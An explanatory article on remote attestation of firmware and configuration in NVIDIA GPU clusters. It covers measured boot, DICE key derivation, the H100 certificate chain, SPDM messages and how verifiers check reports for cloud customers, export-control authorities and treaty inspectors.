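# Remote attestation of firmware and configuration in GPU clusters: what a verifier learns and whom it must trust

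## What remote attestation is and who takes part

In remote attestation, a computing device gives a distant party signed proof of its identity, the firmware it started and its configuration. Firmware is the low-level software stored in a piece of hardware. It runs before any operating system and controls what the hardware does. The device signs a report with a key that no other device should hold, and the distant party checks the signature and compares the report's contents with the values it expects. Someone who tampered with a program could also change what it reports about itself, so remote attestation normally relies on keys and fixed code in hardware.

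GPU clusters are data centers full of graphics processing units, the chips on which companies train and run large AI models. The Trusted Computing Group, in *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), reports that customers no longer want to leave hardware security to the cloud operator alone and expect continuous proof from a distance. The group writes standards for the technology that provides such proof, so it has an interest in the claim. But export-control officials and would-be treaty inspectors have similar questions about what is inside these data centers.

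### Hashes, signatures, certificates and nonces

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called a hash, which is 256 bits long for the common function SHA-256. Changing a single bit of the file gives an unrelated hash, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same hash. Anyone who knows the hash of an approved firmware image can therefore recognise that image without keeping a copy. A measurement is a hash that a device computes and records for a piece of its firmware or configuration, and a reference value is the measurement that approved firmware should give. A match shows that the code is the approved code, but not that the code is good. According to the Trusted Computing Group, a hash is meaningful to a customer only when it can be traced to an audit or to published software that others can inspect.

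A digital signature works with two mathematically linked keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key, which anyone can use to check that the private key's holder signed exactly this message. The check doesn't show who the holder is, so the verifier also needs a certificate, which is a signed statement from another party that a given public key belongs to a given device or company. That party's key may need its own certificate, so certificates form a chain that ends in a root key the verifier has already decided to trust. For chips, the root key normally belongs to the manufacturer. NVIDIA's chain, for example, runs from a company root key to a key inside each GPU. Gloria Z (2026) points out in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, an essay on hardware-isolated computing, that without the chain the verifier knows only that some key signed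 the hash.

Because an old signature still verifies, an operator could save a good report, load altered firmware and then resend the saved report. To prevent this, the verifier sends a fresh random number, called a nonce, with each request, and the device must include it in the data it signs.

### Secure boot and measured boot

A computer starts in stages. Code in read-only memory loads the firmware, the firmware loads a bootloader, and the bootloader loads the core of the operating system. Each stage can inspect the next before handing over control. In secure boot, it runs the next stage only if an approved signer has signed it. In measured boot, it hashes the next stage, stores the hash where later software cannot erase it, and runs the stage whatever the hash is.

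Measured boot on ordinary computers goes back to the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip on the mainboard that holds keys and keeps a record of the start-up. Many processors now contain the same functions. The Trusted Computing Platform Alliance, forerunner of the Trusted Computing Group, specified the TPM around 2000. *Secure Boot and Authenticated Boot Processes*, from the book *Trusted Computing Platforms*, explains that the alliance called the idea "authenticated boot", meaning that the machine may end up in any state but can report which one.

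The record itself is simple. A TPM has a set of registers, usually 24 for each hash function it supports, and during start-up software can only extend them, never write a value of its choice. The US National Security Agency (NSA), in *Boot Security Modes and Recommendations* (2019), gives the rule. The TPM appends the new measurement *m* to the register's present value *R*, hashes the two together and stores the result:

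*R*(new) = H( *R*(old) ‖ *m* )

After three stages, a register that began at zero holds H(H(H(0 ‖ *m*₁) ‖ *m*₂) ‖ *m*₃), where H is the hash function and ‖ means concatenation. Malware that starts at stage two can add entries but cannot remove its own, and no practical series of additions will restore the value a clean start would have given. A separate log lists the individual measurements. The verifier replays the log and checks whether the result matches the value the TPM signed.

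Secure boot alone is not enough for a remote verifier, because it works locally and the verifier cannot observe it. NSA's *Guidance for Managing UEFI Secure Boot* (2025), which covers the version in ordinary PCs and servers, notes that it has no built-in way to prove its state to an outsider, beyond commands that an administrator runs on the machine. Machines infected with BlackLotus, malware that exploited a flaw in a Windows bootloader, continued to show Secure Boot as active and enforcing after they had lost access to its lists of allowed and forbidden software. Secure boot also accepts signed firmware with a known vulnerability until someone adds that firmware to the forbidden list, and in the BlackLotus case the additions would have overflowed the memory that many devices reserve for the list. A measurement would at least let a verifier identify which version had run.

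Measured boot records the code that runs at start-up but doesn't block it. If malware runs, the TPM records its hash, which helps only if somebody reads the record and acts on it. The reader also needs reference values to compare with the recorded hashes. When NSA published *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) Use Cases* (2024), few hardware and software vendors supplied them. NVIDIA supplies them for its data-center GPUs in signed files called Reference Integrity Manifests (RIMs). NSA recommends running both measured boot and Secure Boot, because Secure Boot keeps unapproved code from running and the TPM's record covers the first moments of start-up, before Secure Boot is active, as well as the lists that Secure Boot uses.

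A remote verifier receives only the measured record, so that is all it can check directly. The record is only as reliable as the code that does the measuring, which signature checks help to protect. Measurement and signature checking both depend on a root of trust, the hardware and fixed code that the verifier must trust to behave correctly because no lower layer can check it.

### The roles, and one exchange from start to finish

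The common vocabulary comes from *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published in 2023 as RFC 9334. The attester is the device that produces evidence, meaning the signed report and its accompanying certificates. The verifier is the party or service that checks the evidence. The relying party acts on the verifier's result, for instance by releasing a key or accepting a declaration. The verifier depends on two other parties. An endorser vouches for the device's ability to measure and sign properly, usually by certifying its key, and a reference-value provider supplies the measurements that approved firmware should give. A manufacturer commonly fills both roles.

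Suppose a hospital wants to run a diagnostic model on a rented GPU server, and keeps its patient records encrypted until it is satisfied about the machine. In one of the patterns that Birkholz and colleagues describe, the exchange would go like this:

1. The hospital's key server, which is the relying party, gets a nonce from the verifier and passes it to the GPU.
2. The GPU, as attester, gathers the measurements from its start-up, adds the nonce, signs the whole with its attestation key (the key reserved for signing reports) and returns the report with its certificates.
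3. The key server forwards this evidence to the verifier unread.
4. The verifier follows the certificates up to the endorser's root key, checks the signature and the nonce, and compares the measurements with the reference values.
5. The verifier signs a result, either a plain pass or fail or a longer list of findings, and sends it to the key server.
6. The key server applies the hospital's own rules to the result and releases the decryption key, or withholds it.

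Birkholz and colleagues describe two models. In the background-check model, the relying party sends the device's evidence to the verifier, as an employer sends an applicant's details to an agency. In the passport model, the device sends its evidence to the verifier itself and then shows the signed result to as many relying parties as necessary. Those parties never need to handle the evidence, which helps an operator who would rather not share details of its machines.

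The nonce shows only that the signature is recent. If the verifier sends the nonce at time *t*₀ and appraises the evidence at *t*₁, it knows that the device signed within that interval, and it can reject the evidence if *t*₁ − *t*₀ exceeds some threshold. The measurements may date from a start-up weeks earlier, and the machine's state may change a second after signing. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), which relies on the same checks of signature, measurement and nonce, treats a pass as evidence whose strength depends on the hardware's design, how current the reference values are, and how trustworthy the vendor's attestation infrastructure is.

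GPU attestation depends heavily on the vendor. *GPU remote attestation with Intel Trust Authority* (Intel, 2026) describes a combined check of an Intel processor and up to eight NVIDIA GPUs, using two verifiers that Intel calls independent. Intel's service checks the processor's evidence and passes the GPU evidence to NVIDIA's service, which compares it with NVIDIA's reference values. Customers can use a local verifier instead of NVIDIA's service, but it still fetches reference values and certificate status from NVIDIA. NVIDIA can therefore be the endorser, reference-value provider and verifier for the same chip. Intel's signature on the combined result adds little assurance about the GPU, although it does add assurance about the Intel processor.

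### The parts of a GPU server that run their own firmware

A GPU server contains many small computers besides the GPUs, and a clean report from a GPU does not cover them. The table lists the ones that matter most to a verifier, using NVIDIA's DGX H100/H200 server as an example.

| Part | What it does | Why its firmware matters |
|---|---|---|
| GPU | Does the bulk of the computation for an AI model | It sets up the chip that holds the model and data in use |
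| CPU | Runs the operating system and sends work to the GPUs | Its system firmware starts the machine and picks what loads next |
| NVLink switch (NVSwitch) | Connects the GPUs within the server at high speed | Data that the GPUs exchange passes through it |
| Network card | Connects the server to storage and to other servers | Traffic that leaves the machine passes through it |
| Baseboard management controller (BMC) | Lets operators manage the server remotely, apart from its operating system | Operators can update other parts' firmware through it |

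According to NVIDIA's *About Firmware Updates*, an operator who has the network address of a server's baseboard management controller (BMC), a user name and a password can update the server's components through it without going through the operating system. Network cards also have their own firmware, and NVIDIA's *DGX H100/H200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 24.07.1* lists separate versions for the ConnectX-7 and BlueField-3 cards.

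The full inventory is longer. NVIDIA's *DGX H100/H200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.07.2* gives firmware versions for power supplies, drives, the chips that route and boost signals between components, and the server's TPM. It names parts from eight other manufacturers, including Broadcom, Samsung and Intel, though a single machine would not contain all of them. To check everything, a verifier would probably need reference values that originate with several companies, and in a cluster it would have to check hundreds or thousands of servers.

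### Three verifiers and what each distrusts

A cloud customer about to send private data or a valuable model to rented GPUs first wants to know that each GPU is genuine, that it started approved firmware, and that confidential computing mode is on. This mode uses isolation and encrypted links to protect data from the machine's operator. The customer distrusts the operator and its staff but usually trusts the manufacturer. The Trusted Computing Group thinks this is reasonable when the manufacturer and operator are separate companies, because an attack would then require them to collude. This argument applies in fewer cases as cloud providers make more of their own chips.

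An export-control authority cares mainly about a GPU's identity, its location and who can use it, and less about what it computes. Firmware matters to the authority mostly because altered firmware might misreport those facts. The authority distrusts buyers, resellers and data-center operators, any of whom might pass chips on to a forbidden customer. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that NVIDIA will require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out GPUs) outside the United States to use its free monitoring tool against smuggling and diversion. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, describes the aim as proof of where the GPUs are. The authority relies on a manufacturer that profits from the sales under scrutiny, but if the manufacturer is a domestic company, the authority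 can at least investigate and punish it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out the technical risk that anyone who extracts a chip's private key can let other hardware pose as that chip and so fake its location.

An inspector from a rival state has the hardest job. Two governments have agreed to limit some kind of AI development, and the inspector must check whether the other side's declared cluster has the chips, firmware and settings that the agreement allows. The operator possesses the machines, can take them apart and may be working with its own government, which may also influence the manufacturer. Gloria Z observes that anyone who holds a chip's key, or can certify a new one, could in principle produce valid reports of any measurements without having the chip. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds that the designer can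 ordinarily sign firmware updates, so the inspector would need some assurance that this authority won't be misused. A Chinese inspector at an American cluster of NVIDIA GPUs would have to consider all of these risks. An American inspector at a Chinese cluster of the same GPUs would have less reason to doubt NVIDIA, but the Chinese hosts would worry about what other information the firmware and its reports might send to the United States.

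The same signed report might therefore satisfy the hospital but be worth very little to the inspector. For all of them, the question is whether a verifier can confirm a cluster's identity, firmware and configuration without learning about the models, data or business it serves, and what the verifier must assume to do so. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes to provide both verification and confidentiality through new hardware, with a tamper-proof enclosure around the AI chip and a dedicated processor that checks claims about its use. Existing clusters are limited to the features their manufacturers built in.

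Existing attestation reports disclose fairly little. Intel's sample result for a pair of GPUs lists the chip model, driver and firmware versions, whether debugging is off and whether secure boot is on, with no field for the AI model or the data. It does include a unique identifier for each GPU, which would let a recipient count chips and recognise them later. It also gives exact version numbers, which Birkholz and colleagues warn can help an attacker target known weaknesses. Anonymous attestation, in which a device proves only that it belongs to a large group, removes the identifier, but an authority could then no longer use it to follow individual chips. The trust assumptions are harder to reduce. They depend largely on who could sign as the chip, and so on whether the manufacturer keeps an escrowed copy of the chip's secret or could recreate it.

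## How a GPU proves its identity and boots only signed firmware

NVIDIA gives each of its recent data-center GPUs a unique secret number, stored in fuses, which are tiny circuit elements that the factory can set once and nobody can reset. Everything the GPU later signs depends on this secret. At each start, the chip computes an attestation key from the secret and a hash of the firmware, and it signs reports with that key. If it signed with a fused key directly, the key would be the same whatever firmware was running, and malicious firmware that read it once could impersonate the chip permanently. Chip designers therefore try to keep ordinary firmware from accessing the long-lived secret.

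### From a fused secret to an attestation key

The usual method takes its name from its central component, the Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE), which is trusted hardware or code that runs before any other firmware. The Trusted Computing Group's *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2024) sets out what the engine does after a reset. It hashes the first stage of firmware and combines that hash with the device's secret. It then blocks all access to the secret until the next reset, and passes the combined value to the firmware stage it has just hashed. The specification offers two formulas for the combination and lets the manufacturer choose:

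CDI = H( UDS ‖ H(FMC) )

CDI = HMAC( UDS, H(FMC) )

UDS is the unique device secret, and FMC is the "first measured code", the first stage of firmware. CDI is the "compound device identifier", which is also secret. HMAC, a standard way of hashing a message with a secret key, protects the device secret better than the plain hash does. Both formulas are one-way, so someone who learns the CDI and the firmware hash cannot recover the UDS.

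A key-generation function then turns the CDI into a private key and its matching public key. If the function adds no randomness of its own, the same chip with the same firmware arrives at the same key pair every time and never has to store it. Longer start-ups repeat the trick. As Embedded Computing Design's *DICE offers enhanced security and unique device identification* explains, each stage combines its own secret with a measurement of the next stage, and erases its own secret before handing over:

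CDI(*n*+1) = F( CDI(*n*), H(stage *n*+1) )

Here F is a one-way function such as HMAC. A change to any measured stage changes every secret after it.

A toy example shows the effect of one changed byte. Suppose the entire firmware is the text "hello", and an attacker changes it to "Hello". The SHA-256 hash of the original starts with a byte worth 44, and the hash of the altered version with a byte worth 24. To keep the arithmetic small, let the device secret be 11, use only that first byte of the hash, and multiply instead of using HMAC. ("Mod 96" means the remainder after dividing by 96.)

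| Step | Approved firmware | Altered firmware |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware | hello | Hello |
| First byte of its SHA-256 hash | 44 | 24 |
| Private key = 11 × hash byte, mod 96 | 4 | 72 |
| Public key = 5 to the power of the private key, mod 97 | 43 | 75 |

A certificate for public key 43 can't verify signatures made with private key 72. The altered firmware also can't compute the old private key, because the engine blocked access to the number 11 before that firmware started. Anyone could find a secret this small by trial and error, so real devices use secrets and elliptic-curve keys hundreds of bits long. The Trusted Computing Group notes that no key derived from the secret can be stronger than the secret.

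The method has two weak points. First, the CDI doesn't reflect changes to the engine. The specification lets a manufacturer update the engine through a secure process that the manufacturer controls, so a verifier has to trust that process without seeing its effects. Second, if approved firmware leaks its CDI, an attacker can use it to impersonate a device running that firmware. The specification does protect the device secret during debugging. While the debugging port is active, any attempt to read the secret must fail or return an unrelated value.

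Legitimate firmware updates also change the attestation key, and returning the GPU to the factory for a new certificate after each update would be impractical. The chip therefore also has a device identity key that stays the same, which it uses to certify each new attestation key. NVIDIA documents such an arrangement most clearly for its BlueField-3 network card, in *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*. The factory installs a certificate for the individual card, and the card generates two more at every start. One contains a hash of the hardware configuration and the first changeable firmware, and the other contains a hash of the firmware that runs afterwards.

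With this arrangement alone, altered firmware could still get a valid certificate, and a verifier would have to notice that the certificate contained the wrong hash. Secure boot is meant to stop such firmware from running at all.

### The boot order of an H100

NVIDIA has published only outlines of how its H100 GPU starts. The fullest public reconstruction is in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a 2026 study by Gu, Valdez and colleagues at IBM and Ohio State University. They modified NVIDIA's open-source driver to record what it sent to the GPU during start-up, extracted the certificates and reports that came back, and compared all this with NVIDIA's patents and talks. They have direct evidence of the driver's messages and the certificates, but their account of the chip's internals is partly inference because the firmware that runs there is closed.

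Three small processors on the H100 matter here. The Foundation Security Processor (FSP) starts the chain of checks. The GPU System Processor (GSP) manages the GPU as a whole. The Secure Processor (SEC2) handles much of the work of confidential computing mode, such as decrypting incoming data and wiping memory. Some boards also carry a separate security chip, an external root of trust, which Gu and colleagues identify as Microchip's CEC1736. An NVIDIA engineer gave the order in a 2024 thread on the company's developer forum about how the root of trust relates to SEC2, and Gu and colleagues fill in the steps:

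1. The external root of trust, if the board has one, starts first. It controls the flash memory that holds the firmware, and it authenticates the FSP's firmware.
2. The FSP's own boot ROM authenticates the same firmware again, and the FSP starts.
3. The driver, running on the server's CPU, places two firmware images for the GSP in ordinary system memory. It sends the FSP the address of the smaller image, with a hash, a public key and a signature.
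4. The FSP copies that image into the GPU, verifies its signature and lets it run.
5. The small image copies in the second, much larger one (the resource manager), verifies it and starts it on the GSP.
6. The GSP starts SEC2.

A hostile operator may control the driver and the system memory in step 3, and so could supply bad firmware. The GPU should refuse to run it, as long as the GPU copies each image before checking it so that the operator can't swap the image between the check and the start.

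The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* specifies a SHA-384 hash and a 3,072-bit RSA signature for step 4. The FSP checks the signature against a public key sent in the same message. This check alone wouldn't prove that the firmware came from NVIDIA, because an attacker could sign altered firmware with a new key and send that key along. The FSP must also have some way to check that the key is NVIDIA's. The documentation doesn't describe this check, but chips commonly do it using a hash of the approved key stored in fuses or ROM.

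Step 6 is the least documented. The handover to SEC2 takes place inside the chip, where the researchers could not observe it. The public has only NVIDIA's general assurance about signature checking at this step, and the product is closed. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) write in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* that the GPU runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed, and that hardware prevents changes to loaded firmware until the next reset. Hopper is the generation that includes the H100, and Blackwell is its successor.

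NVIDIA dates firmware authentication to the Volta generation of 2017, but the on-chip root of trust and measured boot arrived only with Hopper. A cluster of A100s, the generation before Hopper, may well reject unsigned firmware, but it can't give a verifier the kind of evidence that an H100 can.

### Where the public accounts disagree or stop

It is hard to establish which processor signs an H100's report because accounts from NVIDIA differ. Gu and colleagues report that speakers in a 2023 talk at NVIDIA's GTC conference assigned attestation to the FSP, while the company's patents assign it to SEC2. In the forum thread, the NVIDIA engineer says that a separate "attestation partition" of the GSP's software signs the messages.

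Gu and colleagues lean towards SEC2 and write that only SEC2 can read the device identity key, but they also report that the device identity certificate corresponds to the GSP's boot ROM. Both can be true if the GSP sends signing requests to SEC2, or if the GSP's ROM briefly has access to the key during start-up. Neither explanation has been publicly confirmed. It is also unclear whether the "fused secret" that goes into the attestation key is the identity key or a second number, and NVIDIA has not published the formula that combines this secret with the firmware measurements.

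In their view, it makes no difference to security whether the FSP or SEC2 does the job, since users must trust both anyway. That seems right for a cloud customer who has already decided to trust the whole chip. The difference matters more to someone judging the severity of a newly discovered flaw. A bug in the GSP's large resource manager would be far more alarming if that software could use the identity key than if it could only relay messages.

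Sources disagree even about which component is the root of trust. The forum engineer says it is the external chip, because that chip starts first, while the kernel documentation calls the FSP the GPU's internal root of trust. On a board that has both, an attacker would have to defeat two separate checks to load altered FSP firmware. A verifier should not assume that every board has the external chip.

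The Linux kernel documentation describes the same boot flow for Blackwell as for Hopper, in which SEC2 has no part. A patch posted to the Linux kernel mailing list in January 2026 likewise adds a single FSP exchange for both generations to nova-core, a newer open-source driver. However, Gu and colleagues found code in NVIDIA's own driver suggesting that SEC2 can also start the GSP from Blackwell onwards. Blackwell may support both routes, or different Blackwell chips may use different ones.

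Less is public about Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell. NVIDIA's current attestation documentation covers two of its networking parts, the NVLink 6 switch and the ConnectX-9 network card. The ConnectX-9 certificate chain follows the BlueField-3 pattern, with one certificate from the factory and two that the card generates at each start. There seems to be no comparable public account of the Rubin GPU's boot order or certificates, and either may differ from the H100's.

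### The five certificates

A verifier that asks an H100 to prove its identity obtains a chain of five certificates, which the table lists starting from the root.

| Certificate | Key that it certifies | Signer | Where the verifier gets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | NVIDIA's top-level key | The root key itself | The verifier's own copy |
| Model | A key for one GPU model, to judge by the name | Root key | NVIDIA's driver |
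| Provisioner | The key that certifies individual chips | Model key | NVIDIA's driver |
| Device identity | One GPU's permanent identity key | Provisioner key | The GPU |
| Attestation | The attestation key computed at start-up | Device identity key | The GPU |

Gu and colleagues state who signs the root, device identity and attestation certificates, and the order of the chain implies who signs the other two. The driver also supplies a root certificate, but the verifier discards it and uses its own copy. Otherwise a compromised driver could create its own root certificate, build four more under it and present a consistent chain for a GPU that doesn't exist.

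The model and provisioner certificates let factories certify large numbers of chips while NVIDIA keeps its root key locked away. NVIDIA has not explained the GPU certificates in detail, but it has described the certificate authorities for the security chips in its switch trays: a root authority, a product authority at headquarters, and below that a separate provisioning authority for each manufacturing facility. GPU production probably works similarly.

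Whoever controls a provisioner key can create a valid identity for a GPU that was never made. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares data-center designs, asks in its requirements that this key stay in a dedicated hardware security module and that the number of certificates it signs be auditable (Palmer, Edery and colleagues, 2023, *Attestation of System Components v1.1*). An auditor with access to production records could compare that number with the number of chips made, but a verifier who has only the certificate chain can't make this comparison.

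The same requirements allow a device's owner to add a second chain, in which the owner's certificate authority certifies the same identity key. An inspector could examine a GPU in person, certify its key this way, and rely on that certificate afterwards. This would protect the inspector against later false identities, but not against someone who already had a copy of the key. BlueField-3 accepts customer certificate chains alongside NVIDIA's, but for its external roots of trust, NVIDIA supports only certificates that lead back to its own root. The H100 chain that Gu and colleagues extracted leads only to NVIDIA.

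### The messages: SPDM

The GPU and the software that queries it communicate using the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), a standard from the industry body DMTF. DMTF released version 1.4 in 2025, and the international standards bodies ISO and IEC adopted the specifications in *Information technology — Security protocol and data model (SPDM) collection* (2026). In SPDM, a requester sends requests and a responder answers each one. On the H100, the requester is NVIDIA's driver and the responder runs on the GSP.

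| Request | Response | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| GET_VERSION | VERSION | Agree on a version of the protocol |
| GET_CAPABILITIES | CAPABILITIES | Find out what the device supports |
| NEGOTIATE_ALGORITHMS | ALGORITHMS | Choose hash and signature algorithms |
| GET_DIGESTS | DIGESTS | Get hashes of the device's certificate chains, to see whether a stored copy is still current |
| GET_CERTIFICATE | CERTIFICATE | Fetch a certificate chain |
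| CHALLENGE | CHALLENGE_AUTH | Send a nonce and get a signature that proves possession of the private key |
| GET_MEASUREMENTS | MEASUREMENTS | Fetch measurements, with a signature if the requester asks for one and the device supports it |
| KEY_EXCHANGE | KEY_EXCHANGE_RSP | Start an encrypted session with the device |

The requester must complete the first three exchanges before any others, though it may save the answers and skip these exchanges after a reset. A device can hold several certificate chains in numbered slots. Intel's open-source SPDM definitions allow eight slots and set the nonce at 32 bytes. When the device answers a challenge, it signs the nonce and a transcript of the messages exchanged. If someone on the connection tampered with the negotiation, for example by deleting the stronger algorithms from the list, the two sides would have different transcripts and signature verification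 would fail.

DMTF calls a certificate that the device generates for itself an "alias certificate". The H100's attestation certificate fits this description, since the device identity key signs it and the attestation key depends on the firmware. DMTF warns that such keys may change when the device's state changes. A verifier that needs to recognise the same GPU over time should therefore record the device identity key and expect the attestation key to differ after a firmware update.

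SPDM support does not guarantee that a device supports attestation, because DMTF requires devices to handle only the first three requests and one housekeeping message. Certificates, challenges and measurements are all optional. The specification also does not cover how identity keys are generated, although it states that the protocol's security depends on identities that are hard to copy. Products also lag behind the standard. As of December 2025, the networking devices covered by NVIDIA's documentation used SPDM 1.1, with SHA-384 hashes and 384-bit elliptic-curve keys.

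KEY_EXCHANGE prevents a relay attack that signatures alone do not stop. A dishonest operator could pass a customer's challenge to a genuine H100 in another rack, return its valid answer, and connect the customer's data to some other device. In confidential computing mode, the driver inside the customer's protected virtual machine sets up a session with the GPU. The two sides use their shared secret to derive separate keys for commands, memory transfers and other traffic, 44 in all by Gu and colleagues' count. A device that did not take part in the exchange cannot decrypt the session's traffic. However, this protects only the party that controls the driver. An inspector in another country usually depends on software at the site to relay messages, and cannot tell from a valid signature which of the operator's GPUs produced it.

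### An open alternative: Caliptra

NVIDIA could resolve several of the uncertainties about the H100 by publishing the design of its root of trust. Caliptra is a root of trust whose circuit description and firmware are both open source. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA announced it in 2022 as a block that chipmakers can build into their own processors.

Caliptra follows DICE closely. The fuses hold the device secret in scrambled form, and hardware unscrambles it at start-up into a key store that firmware can use but not read. Code in ROM derives the device identity key from the secret, then derives a second identity key by mixing in random data that can be set after manufacture, for instance by the chip's owner. Each firmware stage also gets its own key, and each key certifies the next. Before running any firmware, the ROM verifies the chip vendor's signature, and it can require the owner's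 signature as well. Anyone can read exactly which code accesses which secret, whereas this is unclear from public accounts of the H100.

Open designs can also be stricter about the protocol. OpenPRoT, an open specification for roots of trust, requires SPDM 1.2 or later and makes the certificate, challenge and measurement requests compulsory. Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the designers of one proposed tamper-proof enclosure for AI chips recommend one of two open-source designs, Caliptra or OpenTitan, for the processor that would enforce the rules.

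Caliptra's design is published, but buyers must still trust the manufacturer. They may be unable to tell whether the circuit in a finished chip matches the design, because checking would probably mean destroying the chip. The manufacturer also still installs or certifies the first identity key.

### What a valid chain proves

If all the signatures are valid and the nonce is the one the verifier sent, the verifier knows that a holder of an attestation key signed this message after receiving the nonce. It also knows that the key traces back, through one GPU's identity key, to NVIDIA's root. Normally the holder is the GPU itself. Forging the result would require a private key from the chain or a break in the cryptography, so this is strong evidence for a hospital renting GPUs from a reputable cloud company.

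The chain cannot show that the private key exists only inside the chip. For its GB200 switch systems, NVIDIA states that only the attesting components have access to their keys, but a verifier has to take the company's word for that. The operator might also extract a key from a chip. Like NVIDIA, Gu and colleagues exclude sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the chip package to probe its wiring, from the threats the system is meant to resist. They consider such attacks difficult and likely to ruin the chip, but losing some chips might not deter a government that owns thousands of H100s.

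A valid certificate chain doesn't establish where the GPU is, what it is computing, or how many other GPUs are in the building. It also doesn't establish that the firmware is an approved version. To check that, the verifier has to compare the measurements in the signed report with NVIDIA's reference values.

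## How a verifier requests a report and checks it

According to NVIDIA's *Introduction* to its current tool, nvattest, one command collects the evidence from a GPU, verifies it and prints the findings. Judging those findings requires knowing the steps behind them. Each step rules out a particular kind of cheating, and several depend on data that NVIDIA supplies during the check.

### The steps in order

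Gu and colleagues also reconstructed the procedure for checking an H100. With some details from NVIDIA's documentation, it runs as follows:

1. The verifier generates a nonce of 32 random bytes and asks the driver for a report that includes it. The driver passes the request to the GPU.
2. The verifier fetches the five certificates that link the GPU to NVIDIA's root key. Any other number is an error.
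3. It discards the root certificate that came from the driver and uses its own copy.
4. It checks the signatures in the chain and asks an NVIDIA service whether the company has revoked any of the certificates.
5. It checks the report's signature with the public key in the attestation certificate, and confirms that the report contains the right nonce.
6. It reads two version numbers from a block of data in the report, one for the driver and one for the VBIOS, which is the firmware in flash memory on the GPU board.
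7. It fetches NVIDIA's reference values for those two versions, in two RIM files, and checks the files' signatures and certificates.
8. It compares the report's 64 measurement records with the reference values.
9. It applies the relying party's own policy to the results.

The report is SPDM's signed MEASUREMENTS message. Each record in it holds a label for the measurement format, a size and a hash. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, which lists the fields in a result, adds a check to step 5 that the report agrees with an identifier in the attestation certificate for the firmware that was running when the GPU created the key.

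### Revocation checks through OCSP

A certificate's signature stays valid after its issuer has stopped trusting the key, so the verifier uses the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) to check whether the certificate has been revoked. The verifier sends the certificate's serial number and two hashes that identify the issuer. NVIDIA's server returns a signed answer of "good", "revoked" or "unknown". The answer includes its validity period, which is one day in the example in NVIDIA's *API Documentation*.

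The verifier can include a nonce in the OCSP request, as it does when requesting the report, to prevent replay of an old answer. NVIDIA's sample command for querying the server by hand omits the nonce and skips the signature check, so it shows the format but isn't safe for verification. The attestation tools check both the nonce and the signature.

NVIDIA's *Releases* shows that the service has covered the H100's own certificates and those for its RIM files since July 2023. NVIDIA can therefore withdraw a single GPU or a whole firmware version. Revocation is the only practical way to withdraw a GPU, because its certificate effectively never expires. In Intel's sample result, the GPU's certificate chain expires in the year 9999, while the RIM certificates expire in late 2027.

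### Reference values and policy

NVIDIA publishes RIM files through a public web service that can list all the identifiers or return the file for a given one. In an April 2025 example on the IETF wiki, the identifier `NV_GPU_DRIVER_GH100_535.104.05` belongs to driver 535.104.05 for the GH100, the chip inside an H100. As with the GPU's certificates, the verifier checks each file against its own copy of a root certificate, so the result depends on NVIDIA keeping its RIM-signing keys safe.

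The wiki page also describes the contents of the file for one version of the ConnectX-7 network card's firmware. The file has five numbered entries: a four-byte value and four 512-bit hashes. It does not describe what each hash covers. NVIDIA had not documented the four-byte value for this card, and the page's interpretation of it relies on an analogy with BlueField-3.

For a GPU, the driver file and the VBIOS file each supply reference values for some of the numbered records. If both files have an active value for the same record, the verifier reports an error. A record may have several acceptable values. Let *m*ᵢ be the hash in record *i*, and *A*ᵢ the set of values that the files allow for it. The GPU passes the comparison if

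*m*ᵢ ∈ *A*ᵢ for every record *i* that has an active reference value.

The verifier chooses the RIM files according to the versions that the GPU reports. An old VBIOS with a known flaw therefore matches its own reference values and passes unless NVIDIA has revoked the signing certificate for those values.

The relying party can exclude old versions in its policy. It writes the policy for nvattest in Rego, a language for access rules. NVIDIA's sample policy requires secure boot to be on and debugging to be off, but sets no minimum version. A cautious relying party would add a minimum or list the exact versions it accepts. NVIDIA's migration guide for nvattest describes a separate result code for a GPU that passes attestation but fails the policy.

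After the GPU passes the check, software in the customer's virtual machine must still switch it to a "ready" state before it will accept work. NVIDIA's older Python software did this automatically, but its replacement leaves the step to the user.

### A local verifier or NVIDIA's service

The verifier can run on a computer that the user controls or in NVIDIA's cloud. A local verifier makes the comparison itself, using NVIDIA's online data, as NVIDIA's *Attestation using Local Verifier* shows. The alternative is to send the evidence to the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS). According to Yeluri, Yoon and colleagues, who work at Intel and NVIDIA, NRAS fetches the RIM files, queries the OCSP service, makes the comparison and returns a signed result.

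NVIDIA offers a third product, Trust Outpost, for sites with little or no internet access. NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes it as an on-premises system that stores copies of the RIM and OCSP data. Customers need an agreement with NVIDIA to use it.

| Route | Where the comparison takes place | What it needs from NVIDIA | Whose word the relying party takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local verifier | A computer that the user chooses | RIM files and certificate status, fetched online | Whoever runs the verifier, and NVIDIA for the reference values and certificate status |
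| NRAS | NVIDIA's cloud | The complete verdict | NVIDIA for everything |
| Trust Outpost | The customer's premises | Stored RIM and OCSP data, and an agreement | Whoever runs the system, and NVIDIA for the data |

"Local" verification can mean running the verifier inside the rented virtual machine or on a separate computer. If the verifier runs inside the virtual machine, a distant relying party sees only the result that the machine sends, and a compromised machine could send a false pass. The relying party must therefore first verify the virtual machine itself through the CPU's attestation. nvattest can also save a GPU's evidence to a file for checking elsewhere, so an inspector could supply a nonce, receive the file and run the verifier on their own laptop.

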